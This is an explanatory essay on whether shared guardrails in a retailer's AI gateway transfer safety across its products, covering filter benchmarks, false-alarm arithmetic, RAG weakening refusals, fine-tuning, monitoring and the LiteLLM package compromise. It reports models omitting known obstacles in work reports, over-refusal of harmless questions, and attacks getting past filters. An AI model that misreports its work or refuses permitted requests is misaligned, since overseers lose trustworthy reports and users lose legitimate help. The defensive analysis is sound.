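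You can't tell from a single opt-out rate which of the two accounts is right. Suppose 90 of the retailer's products use the gateway and six switch off its filter, so 93% keep it. The filter may still cover 99% of the risk on the gateway if the six are internal tools that summarise meetings, but only 60% if they include the customer-service assistant and the service that issues refunds. To tell which, the platform team has to check which six products switched off the filter, what each one can do, and whether its team put another safeguard in place.

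## Do shared safeguards carry alignment properties from one product to the next?

If every team on the retailer's gateway keeps the wrapper and installs each new version on time, all 90 products run the same checks on their models' inputs and outputs. The products may still not share an alignment property, meaning a way people want an AI system to behave, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest or staying within its task. A shared check can remove card numbers from every product's messages, but it may not have the facts needed to determine whether a reply is honest, because those facts differ between products.

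### Rules that mean the same everywhere

Google's Safe Coding enforces a rule that no untrusted text may reach certain functions. The rule works as well in an email service as in a photo album, because browsers treat text the same way in both. A compiler can enforce it regardless of what the application is for.

A few safeguards for AI products come close to this. Payment-card numbers have known lengths, and the last digit is a check digit that software can calculate from the others, so nine in ten random numbers fail the check. A filter can therefore find most card numbers in any product's text. The retailer's payment service still needs an exception because it has to pass the number on.

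Harmlessness depends much more on the product. The retailer sells painkillers, and somebody asks, "How many of these can I take in a day?" The customer-service assistant should probably refer the customer to the leaflet or a pharmacist. A tool for the retailer's pharmacists should answer, and refusing could do harm. If the shared filter receives only the question, it has to give the same result in both products, so it will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model behind the filter wouldn't solve this, because the filter needs information about who is asking and what the product is for.

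The same is true of honesty and of staying within a task. Whether "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" is true depends on the order record. Issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job, but a tool that writes product descriptions should not issue them.

Common safeguards can be roughly sorted by what a check has to know:

| Safeguard | What the check has to know | How well one version travels |
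|---|---|---|
| Mask card numbers | The format of a card number | Well, except in products that handle payments |
| Block a named tool, or refunds above a fixed amount | The tool and the amount | Well, wherever the same limit makes sense |
| Mask people's names | Which words are names | Fairly well, with mistakes |
| Filter hateful or violent text | Who wrote it, and why | Fairly well in customer chat, badly for staff who read abuse reports |
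| Judge medical or financial advice | The user, the product and the applicable rules | Badly |
| Check that a reply is true | The facts | Only with access to the product's own records |
| Keep the model to its task | The task | Only if each product supplies its own rule |

Finance provides some evidence for the row on advice. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed content risks specific to that industry and tested existing guardrails, which missed most of them. If the retailer's assistant starts to sell a store credit card, a general filter for hate and violence will probably do little to stop it from giving bad advice about debt.

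One response is to share the tools and let each product team judge what is appropriate. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) describe IBM's version in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*. They argue that a tourism application, a human-resources chatbot and an application for children need different answers to the same questions. They also found hardly any public data for teaching a model how to discuss a company's competitors, which is a normal concern for a business but not a general safety risk.

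IBM's format is a file that lawyers can read and software can use. For each risk, it lists what a reply must not contain, what it may contain and how the model should decline. It can also name an exception, a signal that the application can log or pass to another agent when somebody breaks a rule. The retailer's assistant could have a file that forbids dosage advice but allows a referral to the leaflet, while the pharmacists' tool could have one that permits it.

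The platform would then supply the format, tests and enforcement for every product, but each team would still have to decide what its product should do. Baracaldo and colleagues found that discussions about this easily produce policies too abstract to act on. A team could also leave the file blank, as many developers on Hugging Face did with the limitations section of their model cards.

### How accurate are the filters?

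*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* compares 22 set-ups on ten collections of test prompts. Five are open-source filters, and five are commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and Enkrypt AI. The other 12 use four general-purpose models as moderators, each with three different prompts, one simple, one detailed and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

Five of the collections contain attacks, and the other five contain legitimate requests that a guardrail should allow. Some of these legitimate requests look dangerous, such as medical or legal questions with alarming words. The score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, so it is not the share of attacks that a guardrail catches.

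| Guardrail | SAGE (attacks) | WildJailbreak (attacks) | PHTest (harmless but alarming) | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts (ordinary) | Delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.28 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.05 s |
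| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.925 | 0.778 | 0.963 | 0.998 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning prompt | 0.983 | 0.895 | 0.821 | 0.972 | 1.86 s |

Azure's filter scored perfectly on alarming but harmless prompts, probably because it blocked so few prompts of any kind. Bedrock's filter scored well on attacks but very badly on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection of prompts that mostly ask a model to play a role. If every prompt in that collection was harmless, a score of 0.112 means that the filter let through only about 6% of them. This may be because role-playing instructions can resemble an attempt to take over a model.

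The two Gemini rows are the clearest evidence of a trade-off because only the model's instructions differ. Asking it to reason improved its scores on attacks, lowered its scores on harmless prompts and made it more than four times slower. With reasoning, GPT-4o and Mistral Large also scored higher on WildJailbreak and lower on PHTest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower on both, so longer reasoning doesn't always improve detection.

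The ranking of suppliers deserves less trust because all five authors work for Enkrypt AI, which made two of the filters compared. Its researchers also produced three of the five attack collections. On one of these, a set of very long prompts, Enkrypt's commercial filter scored a perfect 1.000 and no other set-up scored above 0.840. The results also depend on how strictly each filter was set, and they describe products from 2025.

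The variation in a single filter's scores across tests is more informative. Azure's filter scored 0.010 on SAGE but 0.816 on a collection of prompt injections, so a platform team could reach opposite conclusions about it from two reasonable tests. The retailer's platform team should test a filter on traffic from several of its 90 products before putting it in front of all of them.

### One million requests

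Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. In this invented example, the retailer's products receive one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
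| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 blocked requests, only 900 were harmful:

900 / 10,890 ≈ 0.08

About 8% of the blocks are right, so the filter stops roughly 11 harmless requests for every harmful one. Harmless requests are so much more common that even the small share blocked by mistake outnumbers the harmful requests blocked.

The same filter looks very different in a product with a different share of harmful requests, even if its catch rate and false-alarm rate don't change:

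| Product | Harmful share of requests | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tool that summarises meetings | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Customer-service assistant | 0.1% | 8% |
| Public chatbot under heavy attack | 5% | 83% |

The filter works well for the public chatbot, but it is wrong more than 99 times out of 100 in the meeting tool.

The assistant's team will soon want to loosen the safeguard, because customers complain when their harmless messages are blocked, while the 100 harmful requests that got through may go unnoticed. Suppose a looser setting catches 70% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.2% of harmless ones. The number of wrongly blocked requests falls from 9,990 to 1,998, and the share of blocked requests that are harmful rises to 26%. A team tracking complaints would see a great improvement, but the number of harmful requests that get through triples from 100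 to 300.

The looser threshold lets through 200 more harmful requests and blocks 7,992 fewer harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if the average missed request does less than about 40 times as much damage as a wrongful block. That may well be true for a tool that suggests gift ideas, but it probably isn't for a product that issues refunds or discusses medicines, so a single threshold for all 90 products will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

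The platform team can also ease the pressure by sending blocked requests to a slower, more careful second check instead of refusing them. Only 1.1% of requests would have to wait for it. If the second check confirmed 95% of the harmful requests and cleared 90% of the harmless ones, 855 harmful and 999 harmless requests would stay blocked. About 46% of blocks would then be correct, but 45 more harmful requests would get through.

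Real filters may do worse than the invented one. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open-weight guardrails (models that anyone can download) on 13 collections of safety and security tests. On average, the guardrails missed 46% to 59% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless ones. The one with the fewest false alarms, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, missed 49% and wrongly flagged 6%. At those rates, it would correctly block 510 of the retailer's million requests and wrongly block 59,940, so fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct.

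That estimate probably overstates false alarms, because several of the collections include harmless text that is harder to judge than a question about a parcel. The test attacks may also be harder to catch than most attacks on a retailer. But the estimate shows why a supplier's advertised catch rate isn't enough. The platform team also needs to know the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, to within a fraction of a percentage point.

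### When can a filter be perfect?

Better engineering should reduce these errors, but for some rules it can never remove them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that could produce any finite text. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule defining forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some computer procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether a given text breaks the rule.

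If such a procedure exists, the filter can run it. Conversely, a perfect filter is itself such a procedure, because anyone can give it a text and read the answer.

If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only a thousand, an engineer could add a list of those texts with the right answers, and the corrected filter would be perfect, which is impossible. For the same reason, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

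Software can search any text for a list of banned phrases, but it cannot determine for every program whether that program would ever delete the customer database. For any program *M*, we can write a new one that runs *M* and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database only if *M* finishes. A perfect filter for harmful programs could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no procedure can do this.

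The proof gives a practical reason to check actions instead of the text that requests them. No filter can correctly predict for every program whether it will delete the database, but a monitor that watches a program run can stop it when it attempts the deletion. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be exact if somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. This is why a ban on a particular tool call transfers so well between products.

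The monitor loses this advantage when the harm is in the content. Suppose the retailer forbids its assistant from sending customers false statements. The monitor can detect that the assistant is about to send an email, but enforcing the rule would require judging whether the email is true. As with AWS Greenlight, enforcing a rule exactly also doesn't make the rule right.

The theorem doesn't establish how often filters make mistakes in practice. Real models have a maximum output length, and for any fixed maximum a perfect filter exists in principle, although finding it may be infeasible. The proof also doesn't set a minimum for the average error rate. Some finite list of texts accounts for, say, 99.99% of everything a model will write. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on that list would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block less than 0.01% of outputs. Building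 it would require knowing the right verdict on every listed text, so it isn't a practical design, but it shows that a filter can be wrong about infinitely many possible texts and still rarely make a mistake.

A low average may still offer little protection against someone who is looking for the mistakes. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of these attacks succeed and each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is at least

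0.0001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $0.50

per request, or $500,000 over a million requests, however well the filter handles ordinary customers. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that people who write such rules state an acceptable error rate, for a particular use and a particular kind of attacker. A platform team that promises its product teams "no harmful outputs" has promised something that it can neither define nor deliver.

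### The same model with added documents

A filter can move between products with its rules unchanged, but the model also has to keep behaving well in each new product. Many products give their models material that a standard safety test doesn't include. For example, the retailer's assistant might look up passages from the returns policy and add them to the prompt. Companies use this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to keep answers accurate and up to date.

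An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They told the models to answer from those paragraphs. Letting the models add their own knowledge in a separate run made little difference. A guardrail model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

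Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often when they had documents. Llama-3-8B had refused almost everything without them, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with them. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

The documents account for only a small part of the rise. An and colleagues found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs. The table shows how often four of the models gave an unsafe answer.

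| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

If the retailer used Llama-3-8B and removed every unsafe document from its collection, the rate on questions like these would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%. Checking the documents is worthwhile, but it doesn't restore the behaviour the model showed without any documents.

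An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a paragraph about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading the police. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its own knowledge. The researchers suspect, but haven't established, that safety training teaches models to refuse a bare question but not the same question inside a summarising task. They found that a single document could change a model's behaviour, and that more documents generally made unsafe answers more likely.

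Gemma-7B's low numbers are misleading because they partly reflect poor performance. It also refused 22% of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed safe and answered well. The models otherwise ranked similarly from safest to least safe with and without documents. A model's ordinary safety record is therefore still useful for choosing between models, but it is a poor guide to how often the chosen model will misbehave in a particular product.

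These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Llama Guard 2 also makes mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. But the experiment suggests that a shared filter may not make up the difference, even if it works as well as before. Suppose the retailer's output filter catches 90% of unsafe answers. With Llama-3-8B and documents, unsafe answers to 0.92% of harmful questions would still get through, about three times the rate for the same model with no documents and no filter.

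Safety tests don't transfer reliably either. An and colleagues found that attack prompts that had worked on models without documents mostly failed once documents were present. A product team that reused the platform's standard attacks could therefore conclude that its product was secure when the attacks were just unsuited to testing it.

### Further training and tools

Some teams also train a supplier's model further on their own examples, such as past conversations with customers. Baracaldo and colleagues note that this can break the model's alignment, so teams that do it need extra protection. The experiment with documents offers a rough illustration because it included Zephyr, which other developers built by training a Mistral model further with its alignment removed. Even without documents, Zephyr gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for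 two of Mistral's own models. Zephyr's developers changed its alignment deliberately, so the gap overstates what a retailer should expect from training on ordinary customer emails about deliveries.

An external filter in the gateway has an advantage here because further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but leaves the filter unchanged. If the model stops refusing, the filter still runs, but it has more unsafe answers to catch.

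There is less direct evidence on what happens when a model gets tools. An and colleagues point out that a document search is a kind of tool, so other tools might weaken a model's refusals in a similar way, but they tested only the search. Tools also bring new ways to misbehave. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot can, an agent can do a job badly and report that it went well.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays from the company's safety documentation that the models performed about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

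This repair is in Codex's instructions, so the retailer doesn't get it if it calls GPT-6.2 Astra through its own gateway. The platform team could add a similar instruction to every product, and for many it would probably help. But products differ in who should hear about an obstacle. If a database rejects its password, a coding agent should tell the developer, while the customer-service assistant should tell the customer that it couldn't find the order and tell the retailer's engineers about the password. The team would therefore have to adapt the instruction and test it in each kind of product, even though the underlying property, honesty about unfinished work, is the same in all of them.

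### One blind spot in ninety products

Products that share a filter also share its mistakes. Suppose each new kind of attack has a 10% chance of getting past a given filter. If all 90 products use the same filter, an attack works on all of them or on none. If each product has its own filter, and the filters fail independently, nearly every attack will work on at least one product.

| | One shared filter | 90 independent filters |
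|---|---|---|
| Average number of products an attack works on | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that it works on at least one | 10% | 99.99% |
| Chance that it works on all 90 | 10% | Practically zero |

Whether one shared filter is safer than 90 different ones depends on what the attacker wants. If every product gives access to the same customer database, the attacker needs only one weak filter, so having 90 different filters helps the attacker. Variety is valuable if the worst outcome is every product failing at once. In practice the difference is smaller, because many of the 90 teams would buy their filters from the same few suppliers and inherit the same blind spots.

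The usual defence of a shared filter is that one repair also reaches every product, which can matter more than the original mistake. Suppose the platform team can fix the shared filter in a day, while separate teams take two weeks on average to fix theirs. The average exposure per attack, measured in products multiplied by days, is then 9 with the shared filter and 126 with separate ones.

The blind spot can't be fixed until someone notices it, and Faulkner and colleagues explain why noticing it can be hard. Privacy rules and contracts often forbid staff to read customers' messages, so a platform team may know what its filter decided but be unable to check whether the decision was right. The researchers tested a possible substitute for staff review, a second model that reads the message and estimates whether the filter judged it correctly. To simulate a move to unfamiliar traffic, they tested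 the second model on a collection from which it had been given no examples.

Trusting every decision by the weakest of the three guardrails would have been right 58% of the time, while the best version of the monitor was right 84% of the time. With Qwen3Guard, another of the guardrails, the best version raised the average from 68% to 79% but helped on only 6 of the 13 collections. So the monitor can have blind spots too, and it can't replace a sample of real conversations that people have permission to read.

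### A compromised gateway package

A gateway can also endanger products that have good filters. It carries their messages and often holds the keys to every model supplier, so anyone who takes over the gateway may get all of those keys.

In March 2026 an attacker tampered with LiteLLM, popular software that companies use to connect their applications to AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages. Both contained code to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them to the attacker. PyPI withdrew the two versions after about 40 minutes. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the attack to TeamPCP.

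LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used in their build process.

The incident is only partly an example of the danger of central gateways. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-to-run copy of the whole program, were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its components. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were safe too. The people at risk had installed or updated the LiteLLM package that day without specifying a version, or had installed another AI tool that did so for them. If the retailer's platform team had run the official image, its gateway would have been safe, but any product team that had installed the package for its own experiments could have had its keys stolen.

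Using fixed versions protected these companies, but it can also leave a product with an outdated filter. A platform team can ease this tradeoff by holding each new release briefly and testing it before rolling it out to every product, with a faster route for urgent security fixes.

LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, but installing it did not protect credentials that had already been stolen. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and replace it. A company whose product teams hold only internal keys would need to replace one set of supplier keys in the gateway. If a hundred teams held their own supplier keys, the company would first have to find out which of them had installed the package.
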